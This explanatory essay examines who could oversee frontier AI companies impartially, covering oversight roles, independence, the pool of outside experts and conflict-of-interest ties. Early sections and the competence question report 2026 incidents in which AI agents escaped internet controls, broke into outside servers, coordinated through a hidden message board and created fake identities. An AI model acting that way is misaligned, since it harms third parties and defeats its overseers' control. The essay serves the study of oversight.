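# Who could oversee AI impartially, and whether independent experts exist outside the AI companies

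## What an AI overseer does and what makes one impartial

AI oversight means assessing, testing, verifying or regulating artificial intelligence from outside the company that makes it. An overseer may be a single scientist, a committee, a laboratory or a public authority. Oversight is most needed for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies know the most about their own systems, but they also gain the most from a favourable assessment. Governments, scientists and the companies themselves increasingly agree that outsiders should assess these systems. Much of the expertise this requires is inside the companies, so anyone appointing an overseer has to find people who know enough and are largely independent of the companies.

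A US Senate subcommittee ran into this difficulty on 16 May 2023, at a hearing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted fixed safety tests before release, and audits by experts from neither the company nor the agency. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," to laughter, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Kennedy then asked whether anybody else could do the job, and Altman said OpenAI would gladly send him some names.

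The offer may well have been sincere, but if Kennedy had accepted it, the head of a company facing regulation would have drawn up the shortlist for its regulator. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies: "you guys will run circles around them." Senator Josh Hawley doubted agencies altogether, because they usually end up controlled by the interests they should be watching, a problem known as capture. Recruiting from the companies would help supply the expertise Blumenthal wanted, but it could also make capture more likely.

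The matter became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, during internal tests of hacking skill, OpenAI's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in the journal *Science*, Thorsten Holz wrote that the labs deserve credit for reporting all this, but that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. That is a little too strong, since Hugging Face disclosed a break-in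 on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models, although the logs that explained the break-in were OpenAI's.

In September, several companies promised to give outsiders access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic's arrangement was permanent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed under a White House accord to hire external safety auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Kennedy's question now applies to positions these companies have agreed to fill.

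### Four jobs under one name

The people at that hearing used the same words for at least four kinds of work, and someone excellent at one may be of little use at another.

Senator Chris Coons had in mind a summary of the science, like those produced by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. In his view, that panel gave governments a common baseline even where they disagreed about strategy. The work calls for wide reading, good judgement about weak or conflicting studies, and the patience to draft in committee. It needs no legal power. In principle it also needs no privileged access, because it rests on published research. In AI this is a handicap, because a panel can summarise only what has been released, and Holz points out that results from tests of unreleased models, and from experiments in containing them, mostly stay inside the labs.

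An evaluation tests empirically what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It requires engineers who can build and run such tests, and specialists in the relevant hazard, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluations, sets out the access these evaluators need. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard, they should at minimum be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, enough time, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. A contract can provide all of this. Without one, testers depend on the company's goodwill. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* describes how companies can restrict the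 accounts researchers rely on and block requests that might expose a fault.

Verification checks a claim a company has already made, for instance that thieves could not copy its model, or that a safeguard stops most misuse. It takes auditing skills as well as technical ones, because the evidence lies in internal records and in what employees remember. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own association, accepts that outside assessment can help to confirm safety claims, though only "in appropriate contexts". More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, ask for far more in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which they signed. They want outside evaluators who work within a company to get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments,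 and to be allowed to talk to staff one to one. A company can grant such access voluntarily, but only a law or a firm contract stops it from withdrawing the access when evaluators ask awkward questions.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to license, forbid or recall a model. These are legal acts that require a mandate from a legislature, a fair procedure, and the willingness to weigh benefits against risks when the evidence is incomplete. The decision-maker need not run the tests but must understand them well enough to notice when they are poor. Marcus told the senators that he leaned towards the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, where a company has to argue that a product's benefits outweigh its harms and scientifically qualified outsiders review the argument. Such a body also needs a legal right of access. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access to general-purpose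 models through their ordinary software interfaces and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, commented in April on draft rules that specify those means. The draft includes access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. No private evaluator has comparable access, and a company can end a private evaluation by refusing to cooperate.

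### Independence and impartiality

Independence means freedom from control or pressure by anyone with a stake in the findings, whether through money, access, career or politics. Impartiality means reaching findings from the evidence, with no preferred result. Independence depends largely on an overseer's circumstances, which outsiders can check in contracts, shareholdings and terms of appointment. Impartiality shows only in an overseer's conduct over time, chiefly in whether they ever report something they did not expect or would rather not have found.

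Independence helps an overseer be impartial but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a tenured professor has never taken a company's money and has publicly argued for ten years that nobody can make a large language model safe. A reassuring test result would damage her reputation, so she has much more reason to look for flaws in that result than in an alarming one. An equally independent colleague who has spent those ten years mocking the idea of AI risk would be just as unsuitable.

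Most real candidates are less extreme, and many have declared views. When Hawley raised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, Marcus volunteered that he had signed it. Pressed on whether he endorsed the pause, he said that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he would instead hold back release to something like 100 million people without external review. A view stated that openly doesn't disqualify a candidate, since it is much easier for readers to allow for than an undeclared one.

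Independence also has to be defined in relation to someone, since candidates who are free of one influence are often exposed to another. The tests for independence from AI companies are fairly settled. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter hold that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. Adan and colleagues extend the definition to include independence from whoever supplies the infrastructure for a test, such as computing power. An evaluator may design a test freely but still run it on an account that the provider can close. In the twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that they examined, authority over a test's design without authority over its infrastructure never brought more than partial independence.

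Governments have stakes of their own. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry and let China or another country move faster. A government that thinks this way has a preferred result, and its own institute may come under pressure to reach it. Governments can also change an institute's purpose. Ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. By July 2026, when it issued guidance on evaluation practice, the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) and had refocused its work on the science of evaluation. That change may have been sensible, but an institute inside a government has to follow a change of course whether or not its scientists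 agree with it.

Philanthropic grants free an evaluator from both, at least until the grant runs out. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. They treat credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. The weak point of grants is renewal, because a foundation with strong convictions about AI can fund someone else next time without ever interfering with a report.

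A shared school of thought is the hardest influence to see, because it need not involve money. Evaluators and the companies' safety staff may have studied together, belong to the same circles, and hold the same ideas about which dangers count. In the comments on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one participant answered criticism of such ties by saying that expertise is rare, and that critics should attack particular decisions instead of inferring harm from who knows whom. This is a fair defence of individuals, but everyone in a field may be honest and still overlook the same thing. Adding more evaluators does not help if they all use the same list of harms and the same scoring method. The AI Evaluator Forum signatories therefore want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to encourage them to publish where they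 disagree.

### Five questions to ask of any candidate

These distinctions come down to five questions, which apply equally to a famous professor and to a UN agency.

1. Is it competent? The answer depends on the job, and for testers it includes the ability to run a dangerous test safely. Anthropic attributed its July incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the security company Irregular, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Public bodies are not immune. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its own evaluations, and that one had created fake online identities, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026).

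2. Who pays and appoints it? Where the inspected company does both, the arrangement is known as issuer-pays, and the inspector has a customer to keep. It is worth asking as well who can dismiss the overseer, or quietly decline to renew its contract.

3. What can it see? OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board, hidden in an internal server that stored software packages. Nobody who merely put questions to a released model could have found it. OpenAI staff did notice activity on the board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. An overseer in search of that kind of failure needs logs and conversations with employees as well as the model. Where access is shallow, a report of "no danger found" carries little weight.

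4. Can it publish? From outside, an overseer whose bad news stays in a drawer looks exactly like one that found nothing. Some secrecy is legitimate. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow companies a time-limited right to redact, restricted to intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The point to settle before the work starts is who has the last word on a disputed passage.

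5. Can anyone act on its findings? The overseer need not hold the power itself, provided that a board, a regulator or a court will use what it reports. Marcus wanted an agency with authority to call products back. Hawley preferred to let injured people sue, to which Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more.

How much each question matters depends on what the overseer does. A panel that reviews published research can do respectable work without seeing internal logs, but a licensing agency would be guessing without them.

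### The candidates

Several kinds of people and organisations could oversee AI. Academic scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, have deep knowledge and public standing, but few of them have a laboratory that can test a frontier model. International panels bring together experts from many countries to assess the evidence. The newest prominent one, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. Government institutes, such as Britain's, test models with public money and official backing. Nonprofit evaluators work by agreement with the companies; two of them, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in the July incident. Commercial evaluators such as Irregular sell testing as a service, and a public authority could approve some of them as independent verification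 organisations, which are private bodies that check AI systems against set requirements.

The companies have also been discussing a standards body of their own, which would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel made the most ambitious proposal in April 2023, a month before the Senate hearing. They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency for AI, which has not been created.

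## How many qualified experts work outside the AI companies

All of these candidates would have to recruit from the same field, and most AI researchers now work for companies. The best measurement for the United States comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed the researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Employment records are a better guide than publications because researchers who permanently leave a university write, on average, 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, so a study that finds people through their papers loses track of many who move.

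The 68% includes many people who don't work for companies like OpenAI or Google. Akcigit and colleagues count as industry every employer that is not a university, a college or a similar school, including insurers and nonprofit evaluators. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) gives a narrower figure. In its data on 150,000 computer scientists, the share of PhD graduates who joined one of six big technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020. Over the same period, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from 61% to 47%, which leaves roughly four in ten who were at neither. The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which have grown enormously since 2020, so the 11% is out of date as a measure of how many graduates join frontier AI companies.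 Even so, many people in industry have never worked for one, and an appointer who looks only at universities will miss them.

### Where new AI PhDs go

The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The two figures are often quoted together and are easy to misread as a split between companies and universities. A summary of the research by MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, rounds the lower figure to 20%. It adds that industry's hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold and that industry's models had become 29 times larger than academic ones. The 70% figure comes from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American computer science departments each year what their graduates went on to do. For 2020, the survey shows 153 of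 219 new AI PhDs going into industry.

The newest results from the same survey, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), show the opposite trend. Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, or 63% if one includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position. Companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of a brain drain.

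The survey does challenge the idea that the drain must get worse every year, but it records only a graduate's first job, and companies go on recruiting after that. Miserocchi and colleagues studied this later recruitment using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the leading AI conferences, which publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones, along with the referees' scores. They compared researchers whose papers were accepted with similar researchers whose papers had similar scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in each of the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Some of the young academics of 2024 will probably leave as soon as they have a paper accepted at a leading conference.

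Governments have hardly taken part in this competition. Of the 442 new AI PhDs in 2024 who went to one of the three sectors, only nine went into government. The survey's figures since 2010 add up to 77 people entering government in the United States and Canada together. This is not a count of government institutes' employees, because they can also hire experienced staff, foreigners, and people with a doctorate in another subject or none at all. But a new public body cannot expect to fill its posts from graduates who were already heading for government.

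Another widely quoted number is that some academics are "100 times more likely" than others to leave for industry. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite it in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on Schneier on Security that first ran in *Nature*. It comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a study by Roman Jurowetzki and three colleagues, which used a statistical model and data from nearly seven million papers to estimate researchers' chances of moving to industry in the following year. The number compares researchers about five years into their careers whose work ranks among the most cited with ten-year veterans who have an average number of citations.

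This ratio doesn't show how many people leave. If, for illustration, a veteran's chance of leaving in a given year were one in 5,000, a young star's would be a hundred times that, or 2%, and 98 of every 100 young stars would still be at their universities a year later. The direction of the result is more useful than its size, and earlier work supports it. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021) had already found that researchers in deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, were more likely than others to move to industry, as were those whose work had the most impact. The academics who look most qualified for an oversight role therefore tend to be the ones companies are likely to approach.

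### Who builds the models and who has the computing power

Companies account for a far larger share of model building than of research jobs. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable AI models. Stanford HAI reports that of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies alone built 87, universities alone built one, and five were joint projects. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, so outsiders who lack experience building such models usually cannot make up for it by studying how others built them.

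The main reason is computing power. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, December 2024) compared universities and companies by their purchases of the H100, then Nvidia's best chip for AI. Princeton had announced that it would buy 300, Harvard 384, and the University of Texas at Austin 600, which put them among the best-equipped universities in the world. The week Princeton made its announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. Academics with any access to such chips typically had one to eight. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre was an exception, with more than 10,000 H100s that academics could use.

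These purchases are two years old, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown quickly since. By the end of 2025 it had the capacity of about 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI. The 600 chips in Texas would be about 1/28,000 of that. The estimate breaks down the total by chip designer, mainly Nvidia, rather than by owner, so it does not give the frontier companies' exact share.

This disparity matters much less for testing a model than for building one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a finished model can help with a cyberattack needs to run it, perhaps many thousands of times, and the company can supply the computing power for that under contract. Computing power becomes an obstacle when the question is about training itself, such as whether a certain training method made a model deceptive. To answer that independently, outsiders would have to repeat the training with the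 method changed, which no university could afford at full scale. They can try it on small models, but then they have to argue that the result carries over to large ones.

### What only the companies know

Experience with very large training runs is one kind of expertise missing outside the AI companies. Klyman and colleagues cite an estimate that Google used almost $200 million worth of computing to train its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. People who have never worked on a run of that size know only secondhand how it goes wrong and which shortcuts engineers take under pressure. Klyman and colleagues fear that the shortage will perpetuate itself, because students will join the companies if that is the only way to learn how powerful systems work.

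Companies also know far more than outsiders about internal deployment, meaning their own use of unreleased models. For example, only someone inside OpenAI could have found its agents' message board. Companies know far more about models already on the market, too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what they keep to themselves: logs of how users and models interact, reports of safety incidents, the data used to shape a model's behaviour after its main training, and the results of internal evaluations.

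Much of this list is data, which companies can share quickly. A competent statistician given a year of incident reports can be doing useful work within a week. Experience of training a frontier model takes years to acquire, and in practice an overseer gets it by hiring someone who used to work for a company. That person's knowledge becomes outdated as methods change, and they may still own shares in the company or feel loyal to it. When a company says that outsiders lack the expertise to judge its systems, they may lack the skill, or they may have the skill but have never seen the evidence.

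Outsiders are strong in other parts of the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluation teams need people who can attack a system's defences, design controlled experiments, analyse data and conduct interviews, as well as people who know the places where AI is used, such as hospitals or schools. None of these skills is particular to AI companies, and security researchers and statisticians have practised several of them for decades.

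Other fields may be ahead of AI in checking whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where laboratories take proficiency tests and reviewers examine the scientific basis of whole methods, and to nuclear licensing, where guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experiments. AI evaluation has few such routines. A measurement specialist who has never trained a model could well improve a team of only AI engineers.

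The case for outside experts is strongest on AI's effects on people and institutions. In Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that only universities bring social scientists, psychologists and lawyers together to study such effects. In the same article, Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, made a comparison with aviation. A regulator can certify an aircraft without building aircraft itself, because the manufacturer has to demonstrate that its parts and processes meet set standards. This is a good answer to the claim that only people who make AI can judge it, but it depends on standards, which are much better developed for aircraft than for AI.

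AI companies have also begun to recruit from this group. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names the economists Alexander Imas, who joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic. All three had published research on the possible economic benefits of advanced AI and are on leave from their universities. Such leave makes outside experts harder to count, because a person can be listed on a university's website while working for a frontier AI company.

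### Which risks corporate and academic researchers study

Outside experts can add knowledge as well as independence if they study different things from the companies, and Strauss and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as being about safety and reliability. They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words that point to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit among those institutions.

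Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic papers dealt with any of these subjects. The widest gaps were in misinformation, with 53 academic papers against 8 corporate ones, and in medicine, with 53 against 9. Universities wrote more than twice as many papers overall, so these raw counts overstate the difference. Misinformation made up about 1.5% of academic papers and 0.5% of corporate ones. The gap was smaller on factual errors and faulty code, with 28 academic papers against 24 corporate ones. Neither group had a paper on users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it.

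The companies, though, devoted a larger share of their output to safety and reliability, 16% against the universities' 12%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The companies concentrated on making models behave as intended and on testing them before release, while the universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias.

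A keyword search can miss relevant papers, such as one on medical advice whose abstract never mentions a hospital or a clinician. The list also leaves out the dangers that frontier companies and governments discuss most, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the 4% and 6% don't show how well anyone covers those. The comparison does support recruiting a mix of former company researchers and academics. A team of only former company researchers would probably be very good at testing models before release but have thought less about what happens to patients or voters afterwards. Recruiting only academics would add more subjects but cover them thinly, partly because academics have so little data on how people use these systems.

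### How many evaluators oversight would need

Whether there are enough outside experts depends on how much oversight work there is. The following estimate is an illustration, not a forecast, and every number in it is an assumption that readers can replace.

If a team of six evaluators spends four months on one assessment, the assessment takes 2 person-years of work. If each company needs separate assessments in four risk areas, for instance cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and manipulation of users, and each area is assessed twice a year, that makes eight assessments per company. Six companies, the number that promised in September to hire external auditors, would need 48 assessments a year, or 96 person-years of work.

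The frequency of assessments is the easiest assumption to check against actual laws and bills. Kalkar and colleagues report that under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months. The Illinois law SB 315 requires an outside audit only once a year, starting in 2028. Changing this and the other assumptions changes the result a lot.

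| What changes | Calculation | Person-years a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 48 assessments × 2 | 96 |
| One assessment a year in each area | 24 × 2 | 48 |
| Three people for two months | 48 × 0.5 | 24 |
| Two separate organisations repeat every assessment | 96 × 2 | 192 |
| Ten companies, four assessments a year | 160 × 2 | 320 |

The lowest figure is for work that may be too shallow to find anything unexpected. Using two organisations for every assessment would come closer to the several called for in the AI Evaluator Forum letter. The highest figure allows for more companies and for models that change every few months, and it is not excessive given the present pace of releases.

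The work also requires more people than the number of person-years suggests, because evaluators have to develop new tests, write reports, train newcomers and take holidays. If they spend half their time on assessments, 96 person-years require 192 staff. If all six companies wanted their four assessments in the same four months, 24 teams would have to work at once. That would require 144 people on assessments alone, compared with an average of 96 over the year. Recusals would reduce the number of available evaluators further, but someone recused from one company can often still assess the other five.

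### Whether there are enough

No official total exists to compare with these figures. Kalkar and colleagues note that there are not yet any criteria for certifying AI evaluators or any institutions to certify them. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. An organisation's headcount is a poor substitute because it includes managers, policy specialists and researchers who never take part in an assessment. A useful comparison of evaluators or government institutes would cover how many technical staff each has on a given date, how many of them have already assessed a frontier model, and how much time they have free for the next assessment.

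The size of the wider pool can be estimated. If all 42,000 researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues followed had been active in 2019, the 32% outside industry would have been about 13,400 people. This is an upper limit, because some had surely stopped working by then, but it covers only the United States. Even if the true number were half as large, the 192 staff in the example would be less than 3% of it, so AI researchers outside the companies are not scarce in number.

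Few AI researchers outside the companies could start this work next month. A professor with doctoral students and a teaching timetable cannot easily spend four months inside a company, and most AI researchers have never built a secure environment for testing an agent that may try to break out of it. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They are giving an expert judgement, not a headcount, and several of them work for organisations that might benefit from the public spending on training they recommend. Still, their view fits the employment figures, since a new job that pays less than the alternatives and has no recognised qualification is unlikely to have attracted a large workforce already.

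The number of qualified experts depends heavily on the task. It should be easy to find forty or even four hundred scientists suited to a panel that reviews published research. People who can design tests, check statistics or study effects on users are somewhat rarer, and most would have to learn how current models work, which might take months. People who can follow a large training run, or read a company's internal records and notice that something has been left out, are in short supply.

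Limited access constrains all experts outside the AI companies. Even if the number of trained evaluators doubled tomorrow, they still couldn't see an internal log that a company chose to withhold. But if a law opened every company to inspection next year, there might not be enough trained people to use that access well. Training and access have to grow together, though a legislature or a contract can change access more quickly.

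In the meantime, an appointer can form a team of six with only one or two people who have worked on large training runs at frontier companies. They can explain to the others what the records should contain, while a security specialist, a statistician and someone who knows the hazard in question do most of the testing. This makes the job feasible with the people who exist now, but it also gives one or two former insiders great influence over what the rest of the team looks for.

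## Checking an expert's ties to the AI companies

Academics who have never worked for an AI company may still depend on one for grants or free computing power. Before appointing any expert, it is worth finding out which ties to AI companies they have and how much each could affect the work.

### The ties to look for

A CV reveals only some of these ties, so an appointer has to ask about the rest.

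| Tie | What to ask the candidate |
|---|---|
| Salary | Does an AI company, or a firm that invests in one, pay you now? |
| Equity | Do you, your partner or your relatives own shares or options in an AI company? |
| Grants | Has an AI company, or a foundation belonging to one of its executives, paid for your research or your students? |
| Computing credits and model access | Who provides them, and could your work continue if they stopped? |
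| Consulting | Which companies have paid you for advice, talks or a seat on a board? |
| Past employment | When did you leave, and what do you still receive from the company or owe it? |
| Hoped-for employment | Have you applied for a job at an AI company, discussed one or had an offer? |
| Friends and partners | Do you live with, go out with or share an office with anyone who works at one? |
| Donors | Do the people who fund your organisation hold shares in AI companies? |
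| Beliefs about AI risk | What have you predicted in public, and what result would change your mind? |

A good disclosure form requires candidates to report every tie it lists, not just the ones they think matter. The form attached to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a study of emotion in AI models, covers most of the ties in the table, including free computing power, shares and relatives. Researchers must disclose these ties even if they believe the ties didn't affect the research. One author reported a job at a bank, and another reported a Swiss public grant that had paid about $70 for access to models.

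The best-known form for AI evaluators is the checklist in AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations, dated December 2025 on Transluce's *Governance* page. The AI Evaluator Forum issued the standard. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, and SecureBio, a member that assesses biological risks, says it helped develop the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in those rules.

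The largest gap in AEF-1 is that its employment question covers only whether staff work for the tested company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. AEF-1 leaves out a job they left last month, a consulting contract that has just ended, and an offer they are considering. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman reports that in one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate because the question doesn't cover job discussions.

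AEF-1 mainly requires evaluators to disclose equity ties. It allows a competitor of the tested company to own part of the evaluator, as long as the evaluator says so. This matters for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a reader of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know whether Anthropic still holds the shares. For family members, AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before testing the company she helped to found, which no question on the checklist would reveal.

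Donors are even harder to trace. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. AEF-1 does not require these donors to disclose their stakes in those companies. Such a donor has less influence over an evaluator than a paying client does, and may even want a critical report. But a candidate who truthfully says "we take no money from AI companies" may still be funded by people who invest in them.

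### How common ties are

In 2020, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they found that the large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding or an award from one. The study is now six years old, and "at some point" covers both an old award and a current salary.

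Whether an expert has ties to the AI companies can depend on what counts as a tie. In February 2024, the US congressman Ro Khanna invited 22 academics to a private roundtable on AI to hear from experts other than company leaders. Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* found that 15 of them had ties to large technology companies, which Khanna had not disclosed. The 15 include a co-founder of Google's AI research team and a law professor who consulted for Meta. They also include people whose only listed connection is through an organisation, such as a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which began with company money, later refused it, and has become increasingly critical of the industry. About seven of the 22 had worked or consulted for a technology company themselves, or had company funding for their own research.

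A statistician was on the list because of one of the looser ties, having helped to found a conference that technology companies sponsor. Days after the roundtable, she announced that she had joined Google DeepMind. A question about past and present employers would not have revealed this, but one about job discussions might have.

The most detailed recent study is about social media research, though three of the companies it covers, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also develop AI. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding, jobs or joint papers that linked the articles' authors to those three companies or to X. They counted links that fell within the journals' disclosure periods of three to five years. They found links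 for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles mentioned any. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had links.

The real figures are probably higher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with some journal editors' CVs and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. But the 49% includes articles whose only tie to a company is that one author had written a paper with an employee.

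Anyone choosing an overseer can learn more from which researchers have ties than from how many do. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a link that the researchers could find, but those who had published six or more of these articles almost always did. Articles with links also attracted about twice as much attention. A similar pattern may hold in AI, as the title of *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests. Someone who starts with the most famous names will probably conclude that nobody is independent, and never ask the less prominent researchers who have no ties.

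People may fail to disclose a tie without meaning to hide it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes researchers who named a company among their funders and then declared no competing interests in the same article. It suggests that they most likely thought the money had no bearing on their choices. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives an example closer to government, a paper that called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Five of that paper's 17 authors held positions at for-profit companies that it did not disclose, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta. Others in the field probably knew about these jobs, but a legislator might not have.

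### What 17 interviews found about capture

Ties to individual experts are only one way for companies to influence oversight. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied which ways mattered most in the United States. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers who work on AI policy. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each saw a list of ways companies might exert influence, could add to it, and said which were most relevant.

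| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which risks and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting research that suits the industry | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
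| Status | Deference to the industry's expertise and prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and friendly relations with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Revolving door; personal networks; group identity; influence over private auditors and standards bodies; public relations | Job moves, friendships, shared loyalties, shared events and advertising | 3 to 6 each |
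| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can read | 1 |

A conflict-of-interest form would miss the channel at the top of the table. An adviser with no shares or grants may still have learned from companies which dangers are worth discussing. The form would disclose some job moves and gifts, but fewer interviewees considered those important.

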